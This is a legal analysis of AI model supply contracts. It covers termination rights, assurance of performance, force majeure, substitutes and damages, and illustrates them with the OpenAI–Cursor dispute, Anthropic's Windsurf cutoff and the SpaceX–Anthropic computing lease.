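The parties can remove much of this uncertainty when they draft the contract. Lord Justice Upjohn said in *Hong Kong Fir* that they may make it clear that any breach of a particular term entitles the other side to treat the contract as ended. He also quoted an older warning that judges should be slow to read such a right into a contract, because the parties could have written it themselves.

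Calling a term a "condition" may not be enough to let a party end the contract for any breach. In *Schuler v Wickman* (1974), a distribution contract made it "a condition" that the distributor visit six manufacturers every week. The House of Lords doubted that the parties meant a single missed visit to end a contract of several years, and held that the manufacturer supplying the distributor could not terminate. A safety clause should therefore also state the consequence of a breach. For example, it could make it a condition that the developer deliver its test results at least ten weeks before releasing a new version, and provide that the software company may end the contract for any failure to meet that deadline, whether or not anyone suffers harm. It also helps to record the reason for the deadline, such as the software company's own testing duty to the hospital.

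American courts also give weight to express terms. In *Mining Investment Group, LLC v. Roberts*, a buyer failed to deposit its money in escrow by the closing date and argued that a court still had to decide whether the failure was material. The Arizona court held that the Restatement factors did not control that question. So an American safety clause could state that withholding test results "is a material breach", which would bring the breach under the termination right that most contracts already contain.

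That right usually comes with a cure period, such as the thirty days in OpenAI's and Anthropic's terms. A customer that ignores the period can lose a case it would otherwise have won. In *CorpCar v. Carey* (2024), CorpCar, a limousine company, had broken its licence agreement with Carey, a national chauffeur service. The D.C. Court of Appeals reversed a ruling for Carey because a jury had to decide whether Carey had itself repudiated the agreement and so denied CorpCar the chance to cure.

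A customer's remedies can also depend on reporting a failure in time. ScreamingMedia licensed two programs from Teragram for three years, but stopped paying and claimed that both had failed. As the First Circuit recounted on appeal, a federal trial court awarded Teragram one year's licence and support fees, $36,816, for the program whose failure ScreamingMedia had reported too late. It ruled for ScreamingMedia on the other program, partly because notice had arrived in time, but awarded it only one dollar in damages.

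Thirty days is a long time to keep using a medical tool after its supplier has withheld a safety report. The software company could ask for the right to suspend its use and payments on the day of the refusal, and to terminate if the developer still has not complied when the cure period ends. The hospital needs the same rights against the software company.

These precautions are worth drafting because wrongly ending a contract is expensive. If the software company does so with $1.0 million in fees remaining, the developer can claim up to that amount, less what it saves by not serving the company. The company would also have to pay for the replacement model, even though the developer had broken its safety promise.

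### When the supplier signals a future refusal

Suppose the developer announces in March that it will stop sharing test results in September. If the results matter enough, this may be a repudiation, or anticipatory breach, in which case the software company can end the contract and claim damages immediately. In *Norcon Power Partners, L.P. v. Niagara Mohawk Power Corp* (1998), the New York Court of Appeals explained that a repudiation is either a statement that a party will commit a breach serious enough to justify damages for the whole contract, or a voluntary act that leaves the party apparently unable to perform.

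A vaguer message is harder to act on, such as a developer writing that it is "reviewing" what it shares with healthcare customers. If the software company ends the contract, a court may decide that the message was too uncertain to be a repudiation and hold the software company in breach. If it continues with the contract and the message turns out to have been a repudiation, it may be unable to recover what it spent in the meantime.

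Under section 2-609 of the Uniform Commercial Code (New York State Senate, *Right to Adequate Assurance of Performance*), a buyer or seller of goods with reasonable grounds for insecurity may demand adequate assurance of performance in writing. Until it receives that assurance, it may suspend any performance for which it has not already received the agreed return, if suspending is commercially reasonable. If the other side does not give adequate assurance within a reasonable time of no more than thirty days, it has repudiated the contract.

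The official comment, which the D.C. Council publishes with its version of the section, explains what counts as a reasonable ground and an adequate assurance. The grounds can arise outside the contract, as when a buyer of precision parts learns that the seller is delivering defective parts to other buyers with similar needs. By analogy, the software company could act on a reliable report that the model had omitted allergies at another hospital. If the buyer can still use the goods, a promise to look into the problem may be enough from a seller of good repute, but not from "a known corner-cutter". If a defect interferes with easy use, the seller must also offer a repair, a replacement or something similar. Under the comment, the parties may define adequate assurance in any commercially reasonable way, so a contract could require a named test on a fixed set of patient notes. A buyer that keeps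 making demands needs increasingly obvious grounds.

It is uncertain whether this right applies to a hosted model. *Norcon* concerned a 25-year electricity contract under which the buyer, Niagara Mohawk, estimated that it would build up more than $610 million in credits by the end of the second pricing period. Niagara Mohawk demanded assurance that Norcon could repay the money, and Norcon sued to establish that no such right existed. The court recognised the right for complex long-term contracts between companies that could not have foreseen and bargained for all the protection they would need, but declined to extend it to every contract. Weil's *A Promise Plus a Right to Win a Lawsuit* describes this recognition as tentative and the New York case law as muddled. Courts in several other states have gone further and applied the Restatement's version of the rule, section 251, to building contracts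 and property sales, but West Virginia declined to adopt it in full.

A negotiated agreement to supply computing power for several years is fairly similar to the *Norcon* contract. A small company that clicked to accept a developer's standard terms is less like Niagara Mohawk. The American Law Institute has published principles for software contracts, but *Software Contracting* (2016) points out that courts can treat them as rules, use them to interpret existing law or ignore them. A business that rents chips outright has a clearer right to assurance under Article 2A of the Code, which covers leases of goods and includes its own provision on the subject, set out in Public.Law's *Insecurity*.

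English law has no general equivalent of section 2-609, so an English integrator needs an express clause to have the right to demand assurance of performance. Even in New York, that right is weak against a developer that can terminate the contract without giving a reason, since it may answer the demand with thirty days' notice.

### Cooperation that never arrives

A supplier may neither refuse nor perform, for example by failing to answer the software company's questions about a new version, so that the company cannot finish its tests. For goods, section 2-311 of the Code covers a party's failure to cooperate when the other needs that cooperation to perform. According to Public.Law's *Options and Cooperation Respecting Performance* (2014), the waiting party is excused for the resulting delay and, once a material part of its own performance is due, may also treat the failure as a breach.

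The excuse for delay applies only between the two parties to the same contract. If a chipmaker withholds information that the buyer needs to accept a delivery, the buyer can take longer to accept it, but the excuse does not cover the buyer's promises to its own customers. A supplier that never agreed to answer questions could argue that its answers are not "necessary to the agreed performance". A better clause would list the documents the supplier must provide and set a deadline for each.

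### RTI v MUR Shipping

A supplier that cannot or will not perform as agreed often offers a substitute. In *RTI Ltd v MUR Shipping BV* (2024), the UK Supreme Court decided when a party relying on a force majeure clause may refuse such an offer.

In June 2016 MUR agreed to ship bauxite, an aluminium ore, from Guinea to Ukraine every month for two years, and RTI agreed to pay in US dollars. On 6 April 2018 the US government sanctioned RTI's parent company. Both sides later accepted that the sanctions were very likely to make it hard for RTI to pay on time in dollars. Quadrant Chambers' *RTI Ltd v MUR Shipping BV* explains that MUR suspended the shipments, relying on a force majeure clause that allowed it to stop nominating ships.

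The clause covered only events that "cannot be overcome by reasonable endeavors from the Party affected". RTI offered to pay in euros, which MUR's bank could convert into dollars on arrival, and to indemnify MUR for any loss. MUR refused. The arbitrators awarded RTI damages because they thought reasonable endeavours required MUR to accept. The High Court reversed the award, but the Court of Appeal restored it by two to one. The majority reasoned that the euros would have achieved the same result at no cost to MUR.

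The Supreme Court unanimously decided for MUR. Lords Hamblen and Burrows held that, without clear wording to the contrary, a party need not accept performance that the contract does not provide for, even when accepting it would be reasonable. The question under a force majeure clause is whether an event caused a failure to perform, and performance means doing what the contract requires. They added that parties do not give up valuable rights without making that clear, and MUR had an undoubted right to payment in dollars. They relied in part on the *Vancouver Strikes* case (1963), in which charterers could blame a strike for their delay even though they could have avoided it by using an option in their contract. MUR had no contractual option to accept euros, so its position was stronger than the charterers'.

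The result seems harsh on RTI, which had offered to cover any loss to MUR, but the Supreme Court considered this less important than certainty. Under the Court of Appeal's approach, a party deciding whether to suspend would have to work out whether the alternative would achieve the same result without causing it any detriment. That was fairly easy with two major currencies and an indemnity, but it would be far harder with two language models. The Supreme Court's reasoning is therefore arguably more persuasive for AI contracts than for the shipping contract in the case.

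Suppose the hospital's contract names the model, and a government order stops the software company from using it. The company offers a rival model and promises to cover any loss. If the hospital's force majeure clause resembles MUR's, the hospital may suspend its payments and refuse the rival model, even if that model performs better on every published test. RTI's offer to cover losses did not help it, and the software company's probably would not either.

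If the contract instead requires only accurate summaries, or allows an equivalent model, supplying summaries from the rival counts as performance, and the software company must make reasonable efforts to do so before claiming force majeure. A company that wants this flexibility should define "equivalent" by a test, such as missing no more than a stated share of allergies in an agreed set of notes. Otherwise the parties will argue over whether the substitute is good enough, which is the kind of dispute the Supreme Court wanted to avoid.

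If the hospital may send its own inspectors to examine how the developer tests its model, the software company likewise cannot insist that the hospital accept a copy of an outside auditor's annual security report instead. But *RTI* concerns a party relying on force majeure. If the developer has changed its mind about allowing inspectors, and the force majeure clause does not cover that, the software company is in breach. Whether the hospital can then end the contract depends on how serious the breach is.

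### Reasonable and best efforts

Companies that depend on others often promise only to make an effort. The software company might agree to use "reasonable endeavours" to obtain the developer's test results for the hospital. If it asks properly and the developer refuses, it has probably kept that promise, and the hospital has no claim for the missing results. This is a fair way to share a risk that neither controls, provided the hospital understands what it is giving up.

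A promise to use "best endeavours" usually requires more than a promise to use reasonable endeavours. In *Rhodia v Huntsman* (2007), an English High Court judge thought that reasonable endeavours probably required a party to try only one reasonable course, while best endeavours probably required it to try all of them. American courts have not consistently distinguished "best efforts" from "reasonable efforts". Listing the steps in the contract is safer, such as a written request within five days, escalation to a named executive, an offer to sign a confidentiality agreement and a search for another developer that will disclose. *RTI* limits what a reasonable endeavours proviso in a force majeure clause can require, but the parties may still agree to more.

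### Which substitutes the Code requires

American sales law sometimes requires a party to accept a substitute. Under section 2-614, as the New York State Senate publishes it, if an agreed method of delivery becomes commercially impracticable without either party's fault and a reasonable alternative exists, the seller must offer it and the buyer must accept it. If government regulation blocks the agreed means of payment, the seller may withhold delivery unless the buyer provides another means that is commercially a substantial equivalent.

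This section would not have applied to RTI's contract, which was for transport rather than a sale of goods. Even for a sale, sanctions that delay dollar payments may not make them "fail". But a sanctioned buyer of chips with a New York contract would have a better argument than RTI did that its supplier should accept another currency, if the sanctions allow the supplier to trade with it at all. Article 2A has a similar rule for leased goods, which the New York State Senate publishes as *Substituted Performance*.

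The section covers how the parties deliver and pay. The official comment published by the D.C. Council uses two older cases to distinguish matters incidental to the agreement from those central to it. In one, a seller who had promised spruce from a particular tract was excused when fire destroyed the trees. In the other, a wartime change to sailing schedules stopped a named shipping line from carrying wheat from Seattle, and the buyer could demand delivery at the line's dock instead.

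Reaching the same model through a different cloud company may be an incidental change, like moving the wheat to the dock, but switching to a different model changes the core of the agreement. In a medical product, even a change of cloud company needs checking, because the new company may run another version of the model or apply different content filters.

### Cover and mitigation

When a seller breaks its contract, section 2-712 (also published by the New York State Senate) lets the buyer "cover" by purchasing a reasonable substitute in good faith and without unreasonable delay. The buyer can then claim the difference between the cost of the substitute and the contract price, plus related losses, less any expenses it saved. If the buyer does not cover, section 2-713 generally gives it the difference between the market price when it learned of the breach and the contract price (Public.Law,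 *Buyer's Damages for Non-Delivery or Repudiation*, 2014). Lessees of chips can cover under a similar provision (New York State Senate, *Cover; Substitute Goods*, 2014). For services, courts reach much the same result by awarding the reasonable cost of replacing what the supplier promised.

Under the D.C. Council's official comment, the substitute need not be identical, as long as the goods are "commercially usable as reasonable substitutes", and the buyer has time to look around. A buyer that acted reasonably does not lose its claim because a cheaper option turns up later. The software company should still keep records of the models it considered. If it replaces a cheap model with an expensive one, the developer will say that the company bought an upgrade, and the best answer is evidence that the cheaper alternatives failed the company's allergy test.

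A buyer need not cover, but it cannot recover consequential losses, such as lost business, that it could reasonably have prevented by covering. This is part of mitigation, the rule that an injured party cannot claim for losses it could reasonably have avoided. Mitigation can even require a buyer to consider the defaulting supplier's own offer. In the English case *Payzu v Saunders* (1919), a seller wrongly refused to keep supplying silk on credit but offered to supply it for cash. The buyers rejected the offer and claimed damages based on the higher market price, but the Court of Appeal held that they should have accepted it.

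MUR could refuse the euros and keep its protection under the force majeure clause. A buyer that has already suffered a breach may also refuse a substitute, but a court may then reduce its damages. If a developer wrongly withdraws one model and offers another at the same price, the software company should evaluate the substitute and record any good reason for refusing it, such as a failed medical test.

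Replacing a model takes longer than replacing a cargo of wheat. The software company has usually written its instructions and filters to suit the old model, and a new one may shorten notes differently or misread other abbreviations. The earlier test results are therefore weak evidence of how the new product will perform. The company has to rerun its test notes, have clinicians check the summaries, agree on healthcare privacy terms with the new developer, and get the hospital's approval. If the results are poor, it adjusts the product and repeats the tests.

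The law should let the company claim the cost of re-testing. Public.Law's *Buyer's Incidental and Consequential Damages* reproduces section 2-715, which defines incidental damages to include reasonable charges connected with cover and any other reasonable expense arising from the breach. Re-testing fits that description well. Consequential damages cover losses from needs that the seller had reason to know about. Many contracts exclude them, so a developer will try to put re-testing in that category. A clause listing re-testing and approval as recoverable costs would settle the point.

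### A worked example

Suppose the software company pays its model developer $1.0 million a year, in monthly instalments. With twelve months left on the contract, the developer stops supplying the model without the right to do so. The cheapest suitable replacement costs $1.6 million for those twelve months, and testing and approving the product again costs $0.5 million.

The replacement costs $0.6 million more than the contract price, and re-testing brings the loss to $1.1 million. The contract caps damages at one year's fees, so the company can recover only $1.0 million of this. It also loses revenue from hospitals that leave during the ten weeks of testing, but the contract excludes claims for lost revenue.

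Other terms could change the result a good deal:

| What happened | What the software company can recover |
|---|---|
| Wrongful stop, with no limits in the contract | $1.1 million, plus lost revenue it can prove and could not have avoided |
| Wrongful stop, with a cap of one year's fees and lost revenue excluded | $1.0 million |
| The same, but the contract also excludes the cost of cover | At most $0.5 million for re-testing, and the developer may dispute that |
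| Wrongful stop by a developer that could have left on thirty days' notice | Probably about $50,000 |
| Lawful termination on notice | Nothing for the period after the notice ran out |

The $50,000 is one month's share of the extra $0.6 million. Courts generally measure loss against what the developer was bound to do, and this developer was bound to supply for only another thirty days. The software company would have had to pay for re-testing a month later anyway. A right to terminate on notice can therefore limit the damages a developer owes, even if it never used that right properly.

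If the company had paid for the year in advance, it would also want its $1.0 million back. Its total loss would then be $2.1 million, and the developer might argue that the cap applied to the refund too. A contract can avoid that argument by requiring the developer to refund unused fees and excluding the refund from the cap.

In the lawful case the software company bears the whole $1.1 million, and its contract with the hospital continues. A longer notice period would help it more than a higher cap. With six months' notice, it could test the replacement while the old model was still running and would pay the higher price for only half the year, saving $0.3 million.

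## OpenAI and Cursor: a model supplier withdraws, then returns on new terms

Cursor is a code editor that lets programmers ask AI models to write and change software. Its maker, Anysphere, is an integrator that buys access to models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and others. In August 2026 OpenAI announced that it would stop supplying Cursor because SpaceX had bought Anysphere. OpenAI did not accuse Cursor of breaking their contract, and in December it agreed to keep supplying it.

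### From the purchase to the new agreement

SpaceX became an AI developer in February 2026, when it absorbed Elon Musk's AI company, xAI, along with its Grok models and the social network X. In June SpaceX agreed to buy Anysphere for $60 billion in its own shares. According to Fortune (2026), it wanted a coding agent to compete with OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code. The purchase closed on 14 August.

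On 28 August OpenAI notified SpaceX that it intended to wind down the contract and proposed to end access on 12 November. *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* describes this as the maximum notice the contract provided. Cursor would keep the models it already had until then but would get no new ones, including Astra, which OpenAI was about to release. *OpenAI reverses Cursor cutoff and keeps its models in SpaceX’s Grok Build* (Constantin, 2026) explains that programmers could have continued to use OpenAI's models in the editor with their own API keys, the codes that identify a paying customer, at OpenAI's standard prices.

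OpenAI extended its 12 November deadline for cutting off access without setting a new one, according to the French technology site Clubic. SpaceX renamed the product from Cursor to Grok Build on 30 November. On 2 December OpenAI announced a new agreement that keeps its models in the product, with "stronger protections" on how SpaceX and its users may use the models and their outputs. Grok Build now offers the whole GPT-6 family, including Astra. Neither company disclosed the financial terms, Reuters reported.

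### Distrust, Astra and rivalry

OpenAI's main reason was distrust of the new owner. It wrote that it could not "be confident that SpaceX will use our technology within our terms of service". It said that Twitter had broken a contract with OpenAI after Musk bought the company, and that Musk had admitted under oath that xAI had violated OpenAI's terms of service. *Access Revoked*, an article in the newsletter AI Central, reports that the testimony concerned xAI's use of OpenAI's models to generate training data, a practice Musk called an industry standard. Musk's testimony supports the claim about xAI, but OpenAI did not specify which term Twitter had broken. Neither breach involved Cursor, which had been OpenAI's customer for nearly four years.

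OpenAI also wrote of "a new level of accountability" for the use of Astra, which it considered a possible critical risk in cybersecurity. It said it typically relies on custom contracts with large partners to make them comply with its terms and to provide for safety at scale. This part of its explanation came closest to a safety obligation. A coding tool sends the model requests from many programmers, and OpenAI may need the tool's owner to help identify one who is writing attack software.

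Musk replied "I couldn't care less" and called OpenAI's leaders untrustworthy, Shah and Kalia report in *OpenAI to cut off AI models for SpaceX-owned Cursor*. Michael Truell, a Cursor co-founder who now works at SpaceX, was more conciliatory. Channel Insider's *OpenAI to Cut Cursor Off From Its Models After SpaceX Acquisition* reports that he said Cursor had trusted OpenAI to be "neutral infrastructure for our business" and that the companies were discussing the problem. He added that OpenAI's models served only about 5% of Cursor's user traffic. Thibault Sottiaux, who leads OpenAI's core products, objected that token usage (the amount of text a model processes) does not measure revenue or value, and asked Truell to publish the calculation.

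Revenue figures suggest that OpenAI mattered more to Cursor than 5% implies. People familiar with the matter told WIRED that Cursor was among OpenAI's five largest customers in early 2026, and that in the spring OpenAI expected more than $1 billion a year from it, according to 凤凰网科技's Chinese retelling, *与马斯克断交，OpenAI失去了一家10亿美元大客户* (2026). AI Central puts Cursor's annualised revenue at roughly $4 billion by August. If both figures are right, Cursor's payments to OpenAI were on course to equal about a quarter of its sales. But OpenAI's estimate predates Grok 4.5, which SpaceX and Cursor released together in July, and some programmers may have moved to that model. Truell's 5% may also be a share of requests rather than spending, in which case a few long tasks could have cost Cursor more than many short ones.

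Commercial rivalry could also explain OpenAI's decision. SpaceX had bought Cursor to compete with Codex, and Musk had sued OpenAI for $150 billion before a jury rejected the case as filed too late. Without OpenAI's models in Cursor, some programmers would probably have moved to Codex. But OpenAI was willing to lose one of its largest customers while preparing to list its shares, and 凤凰网科技 reports that OpenAI acknowledged the decision might damage its reputation among developers. OpenAI also gave the longest notice it could, which a company trying only to hurt a rival would have had little reason to do.

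The offer to let programmers use their own keys is mixed evidence on whether OpenAI feared that SpaceX would misuse its models. The models would still have produced answers inside an editor that SpaceX controlled, which counts against such a fear. But each programmer would have had a direct account with OpenAI, which could have closed the accounts of those who broke its terms.

The commercial and safety motives also overlap. A ban on training other models with OpenAI's outputs protects its business from imitation. It may also make misuse harder, because a model trained on Astra's answers could acquire some of Astra's hacking skill without its safeguards. OpenAI did not make this argument in its notice, though it would have strengthened the case for withholding Astra.

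The December agreement is consistent with either explanation. Musk still controlled SpaceX, and his companies' record had not changed. OpenAI credited technical progress by both teams, the new protections and continued investment in its own safeguards. If the protections limit what SpaceX can do with the outputs, they answer the concern that OpenAI raised in August. But OpenAI has not described them, and Clubic points out that nobody outside the companies can tell what would prevent another dispute. TechCrunch, whose report Clubic summarises, hypothesised that OpenAI wanted the revenue before its share listing, and that SpaceX might want OpenAI as a customer for its data centres. No evidence has confirmed either hypothesis.

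### How the change-of-control clause worked

A change-of-control clause lets one side end a contract when somebody new takes control of the other side, usually by buying most of its shares. Without one, the contract ordinarily continues after the sale, because the company that signed it still exists. A clause that forbids a party to assign (transfer) the contract may not cover the sale. In *Meso Scale Diagnostics v Roche* (2013), Delaware's Court of Chancery held that a common type of merger, in which the acquired company survives as a subsidiary of the buyer, was not an assignment.

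OpenAI has not published its contract with Cursor, so its notice is the only account of the change-of-control clause. According to the notice, the contract gave OpenAI "a limited time window" to cancel after a change of control, and OpenAI chose the latest date it could. The proposed shutoff date was exactly ninety days after the purchase closed, so the contract probably required any cancellation to take effect within ninety days of the sale, although OpenAI has not confirmed this.

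A window like this gives the supplier time to find out what the new owner intends, and the customer knows that the threat will end on a fixed date. But it also encourages the supplier to give notice before negotiations have finished, because it loses the right if it waits too long. OpenAI called 12 November a "proposed" date, and Truell said on the day of the notice that the companies were talking. OpenAI may have given notice partly to preserve its bargaining position.

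The November extension carried a legal risk for OpenAI. If its right to cancel expired that day, SpaceX could have argued that OpenAI had given up the right by continuing to supply Cursor, and was bound for the rest of the contract's term. The usual precaution is a short written agreement that moves the deadline and preserves each side's rights. The companies have not said whether they signed one.

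The clause did not require OpenAI to prove that anyone had broken a promise. OpenAI's other options were much weaker. It could not easily have terminated for cause, because Twitter's and xAI's breaches concerned other contracts. SpaceX had not repudiated the Cursor contract, because OpenAI had only a prediction about how SpaceX would behave. OpenAI could have tried to demand adequate assurance of performance, but that right may not cover a hosted model, and SpaceX might have answered with a promise and some supporting detail.

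OpenAI could cancel without giving a reason, so no court or arbitrator had to examine the reasons it gave. American law implies a duty of good faith in every contract, but courts seldom use it to override an express right to terminate. This freedom lets a supplier act on a well-founded suspicion it cannot yet prove, but it can also harm a customer that has done nothing wrong.

Cursor received 76 days' notice, more than twice the 30 days under Anthropic's standard terms. The software company with the hospital tool needs ten weeks to test a replacement model, so 76 days' notice would leave it only six days to choose one. It would also bear the whole cost of the change.

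An integrator that may one day be sold could ask for a narrower clause. The clause might let the supplier cancel only if the buyer is on a list of named competitors, or only if the buyer refuses to agree in writing to the existing usage rules. The integrator could also ask for six months' notice, and for the supplier to say before the sale closes whether it would cancel. An early answer would help the buyer too, since the integrator may be worth less without the supplier's models.

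### Why nobody needed an excuse

OpenAI's contract with Cursor let it cancel after a sale, so it could lawfully end supply without relying on frustration, impracticability or force majeure. Without that right, OpenAI's doubts about SpaceX would not have excused it from supplying Cursor, because it could still have performed the contract.

If Cursor had promised a customer access to OpenAI's models, it might have needed an excuse for failing to provide it, and that excuse would have been weak. Anysphere accepted SpaceX's offer when its contract let OpenAI cancel after a change of control. In England, the barge case would count against Anysphere because it chose to sell. An American court would probably find that the contract had warned Anysphere of the risk.

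The hospital could similarly lose its tool if the software company sells itself to a rival of its model developer. The hospital could require advance notice of any sale and the right to end the contract without charge if the new owner loses access to the approved model. It could also require the software company to have a tested replacement ready before the sale closes.

### The models OpenAI withheld

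OpenAI's refusal to supply future models affected Cursor before the shutoff date. Programmers choose coding tools partly for access to the newest models, so a company that cannot offer them may lose customers while its supply contract is still running.

Whether a supplier may withhold new models during the notice period depends on what it has promised. If the contract lists particular models, the customer has no right to any others. If it promises every model the supplier makes generally available, withholding one is a breach, even when the supplier has validly given notice to end the contract. Cursor has not publicly claimed that OpenAI broke such a promise. An integrator that needs new models should ask for the broader wording and have it apply until the last day of supply.

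A frozen set of models can help an integrator with safety obligations. The software company must test every new version before doctors use it, so a freeze gives it more time to prepare the replacement. But an older model may have faults that the developer has corrected only in its successor. If the hospital's contract requires the company to adopt safety improvements promptly, the developer's refusal could put the company in breach while the service appears to be working normally. The company could ask its supplier to keep providing safety fixes during the notice period, even if the supplier withholds more capable models.

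### Cursor's customers and the EU switching rules

Cursor's customers had no say in these decisions. Their contracts were with Anysphere, and OpenAI's standard terms exclude claims by third parties. Its custom contract with Cursor probably did the same, so a company whose programmers relied on OpenAI's models in Cursor probably could not have sued OpenAI for withdrawing them. A claim against Anysphere would have depended on whether it had promised those models.

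Many customers could have chosen another model in the same editor. Hours after OpenAI's announcement, Anthropic said that it planned to add computing capacity for Claude in Cursor. Switching would have been harder for a bank that had approved only OpenAI's models for its code, because it would have had to review another developer's security and data terms. If its programmers had used their own OpenAI keys instead, the bank would have become OpenAI's direct customer and would have had to accept its terms on usage, indemnities and liability. Customers had no end date to plan around from 12 November until the new agreement, and any that switched before the agreement paid for a move they turned out not to need.

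The Next Web's *OpenAI to stop supplying models to Cursor after SpaceX acquisition* (2026) explains that, under the European Union's Data Act, cloud customers have been able since September 2025 to switch provider on two months' notice and move their assets within thirty days. From January 2027 the provider may not charge for the switch. These rules help customers leave a provider but do not require the provider to keep supplying them, so The Next Web concludes that European programmers had only the notice in "a contract they never saw".

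It is also unsettled whether the rules cover access to a model through an API, and according to The Next Web, nobody has ruled on the question. The Act applies to "data processing services", which broadly means on-demand network access to shared computing resources that can scale with demand. A hosted model resembles such a service, because the developer runs it on shared machines and customers use as much as they need. A developer could argue that its customers buy a model's answers and do not control the machines.

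Even after a favourable ruling, the Act's switching rules would protect only customers in the EU, and OpenAI's customer was Anysphere, an American company. If the rules apply to Cursor, a programmer in Lyon who uses it could rely on them to move her data to another editor, but they would give her no right against OpenAI because she is Anysphere's customer.

Moving data also helps a customer less when it is switching models than when it is switching databases. The hospital's software company probably already has copies of its instructions, filters and test notes, but it would lose the old model's way of summarising, which the developer cannot export to a rival's model and would not hand over. To help in this situation, a legal rule would need to set a minimum notice period for the supplier, perhaps a longer one for medical and other high-risk uses, with an exception for suppliers that must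 act quickly to stop dangerous misuse.

### Anthropic and Windsurf

Anthropic had withdrawn from a similar relationship a year earlier, with much less notice. In June 2025, shortly after reports that OpenAI planned to buy the coding tool Windsurf for $3 billion, Anthropic cut nearly all of Windsurf's direct access to Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet. Windsurf said it had received less than a week's notice, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic cuts Claude access for Windsurf after OpenAI's $3B takeover news* (2025). Windsurf kept some capacity through other providers, let users enter their own Anthropic keys, and offered Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro at a 25% discount.

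Anthropic openly gave a commercial reason. Its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, confirmed that the reported purchase was the main cause and said "it would be odd for us to be selling Claude to OpenAI". He also cited limited computing capacity, although Windsurf said it had always been willing to pay for what it used. Before the cutoff, Anthropic had also withheld direct access to Claude 4 from Windsurf at the model's launch, while Cursor and GitHub Copilot seemed to have it, according to The American Bazaar (2025).

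AI Central presents the Windsurf cutoff as enforcement of Anthropic's ban on using its models to build competing AI systems. Kaplan's explanation does not support that, because he objected to supplying a future competitor and did not accuse Windsurf of breaking a rule. That description better fits Anthropic's decision two months later to revoke OpenAI's access, after it discovered that OpenAI employees had used Claude for internal benchmarking.

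Neither company has published the Windsurf contract, so it is unclear how Anthropic could act within a week when its standard terms now require thirty days' notice to end a contract without cause. Anthropic may have reduced capacity it had never promised to provide. A clause like Cursor's would have protected Windsurf better, because it applies only after a sale. OpenAI's purchase of Windsurf fell through the following month and another AI coding company, Cognition, bought it instead, so under such a clause Anthropic could have cancelled only after the sale to Cognition.

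## SpaceX, Anthropic and Nvidia: safety terms in contracts for computing power and chips

In May 2026, SpaceX began renting computing power to Anthropic. Anthropic took all of Colossus 1, a data centre in Memphis, Tennessee, with more than 220,000 Nvidia chips, and later added capacity in Colossus 2. It uses the chips for its Claude models, which compete with SpaceX's Grok. Musk said SpaceX could take the computing power back if Anthropic's AI harmed humanity.

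### How long SpaceX and Anthropic are bound

SpaceX disclosed the price on 20 May in the prospectus for its share sale. According to the passage Willison (2026) quotes, Anthropic agreed to pay $1.25 billion a month through May 2029, with a lower fee in May and June, and either party could end the agreements "upon 90 days' notice". Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Pay SpaceX Nearly $45 Billion for Computing Deal* (2026) gives the total over three years.

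A week later Musk gave a different account. According to Gizmodo's *Elon Musk Is Already Preparing to Evict Anthropic from SpaceX’s Data Center*, he wrote on X, "This is a 180 day lease with 90 day notice mutual cancellation thereafter." He added that SpaceX had asked for the short lease, would give Anthropic "a reasonable off-ramp", and might need the capacity back if computing power became scarce. If so, SpaceX could count on six months of fees, which The Next Web's *Musk walks back the Anthropic Colossus deal to a six-month lease* valued at no more than $7.5 billion.

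SpaceX's final prospectus, dated 12 June, mostly reconciles the two accounts. *Anthropic and SpaceX* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026), a newsletter article comparing the two companies' filings, quotes a sentence from it that was missing from the May version, saying that either party could give 90 days' notice "after the initial three-month period". Three months plus 90 days is about 180 days, so Musk was probably counting the notice period as part of the lease. The payments would continue until May 2029 if neither side left early.

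The 180 days, counted from the announcement on 6 May, ended on 2 November, but the companies had replaced the terms by then. Anthropic's *Form S-1* (2026), the prospectus it filed on 26 October before its November share listing, disclosed a commitment of up to $120.5 billion under two agreements with SpaceX's AI subsidiary. The monthly fee rises to about $3.1 billion once SpaceX has delivered all the capacity, which Anthropic expected in December. Neither side may give notice until January 2027 under one agreement and March 2027 under the other.

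| Account | Monthly fee | Either side may first give notice | Earliest end |
|---|---|---|---|
| SpaceX's May filing | $1.25 billion | No minimum stated | 90 days after notice |
| Musk's posts, read literally | Not stated | Early November 2026 | End of January 2027 |
| SpaceX's June prospectus | $1.25 billion | August 2026 | Early November 2026 |
| Anthropic's October prospectus | About $3.1 billion at full delivery | January and March 2027 | Early April and end of May 2027 |

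So the relationship had more than doubled in value by the end of Musk's 180 days, and both sides had given up, for several months, the right to leave. On 18 November Musk said Anthropic had told him it was "extremely likely" to keep renting and would probably want another 10 gigawatts, according to IBTimes UK's *SpaceX in Mad Dash to Finish New Data Centres*. Anthropic has not announced an order of that size.

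SpaceX has a strong financial reason to keep Anthropic as a customer. One customer, which Bloomberg reported was Anthropic, supplied 34.5% of SpaceX's revenue in the third quarter. *SpaceX earns billions renting AI compute to Anthropic and Google* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that renting computing power to the two companies now brings in more than half of SpaceX's income.

### Why the contracts are hard to check

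American companies that sell shares to the public must file certain important contracts with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), where anyone can read them. These include an ordinary commercial contract if the company's business is "substantially dependent" on it. In May the SEC's staff asked SpaceX whether it had considered filing its agreements with Anthropic.

According to Cape Fear Advisors, SpaceX's lawyers replied on 1 June that the company did not have to. They argued that SpaceX did not substantially depend on the contract, because it could easily rent the capacity to someone else or use it for its own models, and because either party could leave on 90 days' notice without penalty.

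The argument was reasonable in June but is weaker now that the notice periods start later and one customer supplies a third of revenue, although the 90-day exit remains. Outsiders know the price, dates and exit terms from the two prospectuses, but they don't know the rules on security, inspection or suspension.

### Musk's right to "reclaim the compute"

On the day of the announcement, Musk wrote that he had spent time with senior Anthropic staff and approved of how they try to make Claude good for humanity. He then wrote that SpaceX reserved the right to "reclaim the compute if their AI engages in actions that harm humanity". Willison (2026), in *Notes on the xAI/Anthropic data center deal*, quotes both posts and presumes Musk himself would decide what counts as harm.

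The terms the companies have disclosed do not support the claim. *Elon Musk called Anthropic ‘evil’ 3 months ago* (Roytburg, 2026) notes that the formal press release did not mention such a right and that it is unclear whether the contract contains one. NDTV's *Musk Once Slammed Anthropic As A Threat to Civilisation* (2026) cites only Musk's posts as the source for an alleged "Humanity Clause". A post on X cannot add a term to a signed contract, because one party cannot change the contract alone.

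Under the June terms, SpaceX hardly needed a special safety clause, because from August it could have given 90 days' notice for any reason, including fear of what Claude might do. The October terms removed that option until 2027, so a separate safety right would matter most between now and the spring. If there is none, SpaceX would have to show a serious breach by Anthropic, such as a breach of the acceptable-use rules that cloud contracts normally include.

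### How a reclaim clause could work

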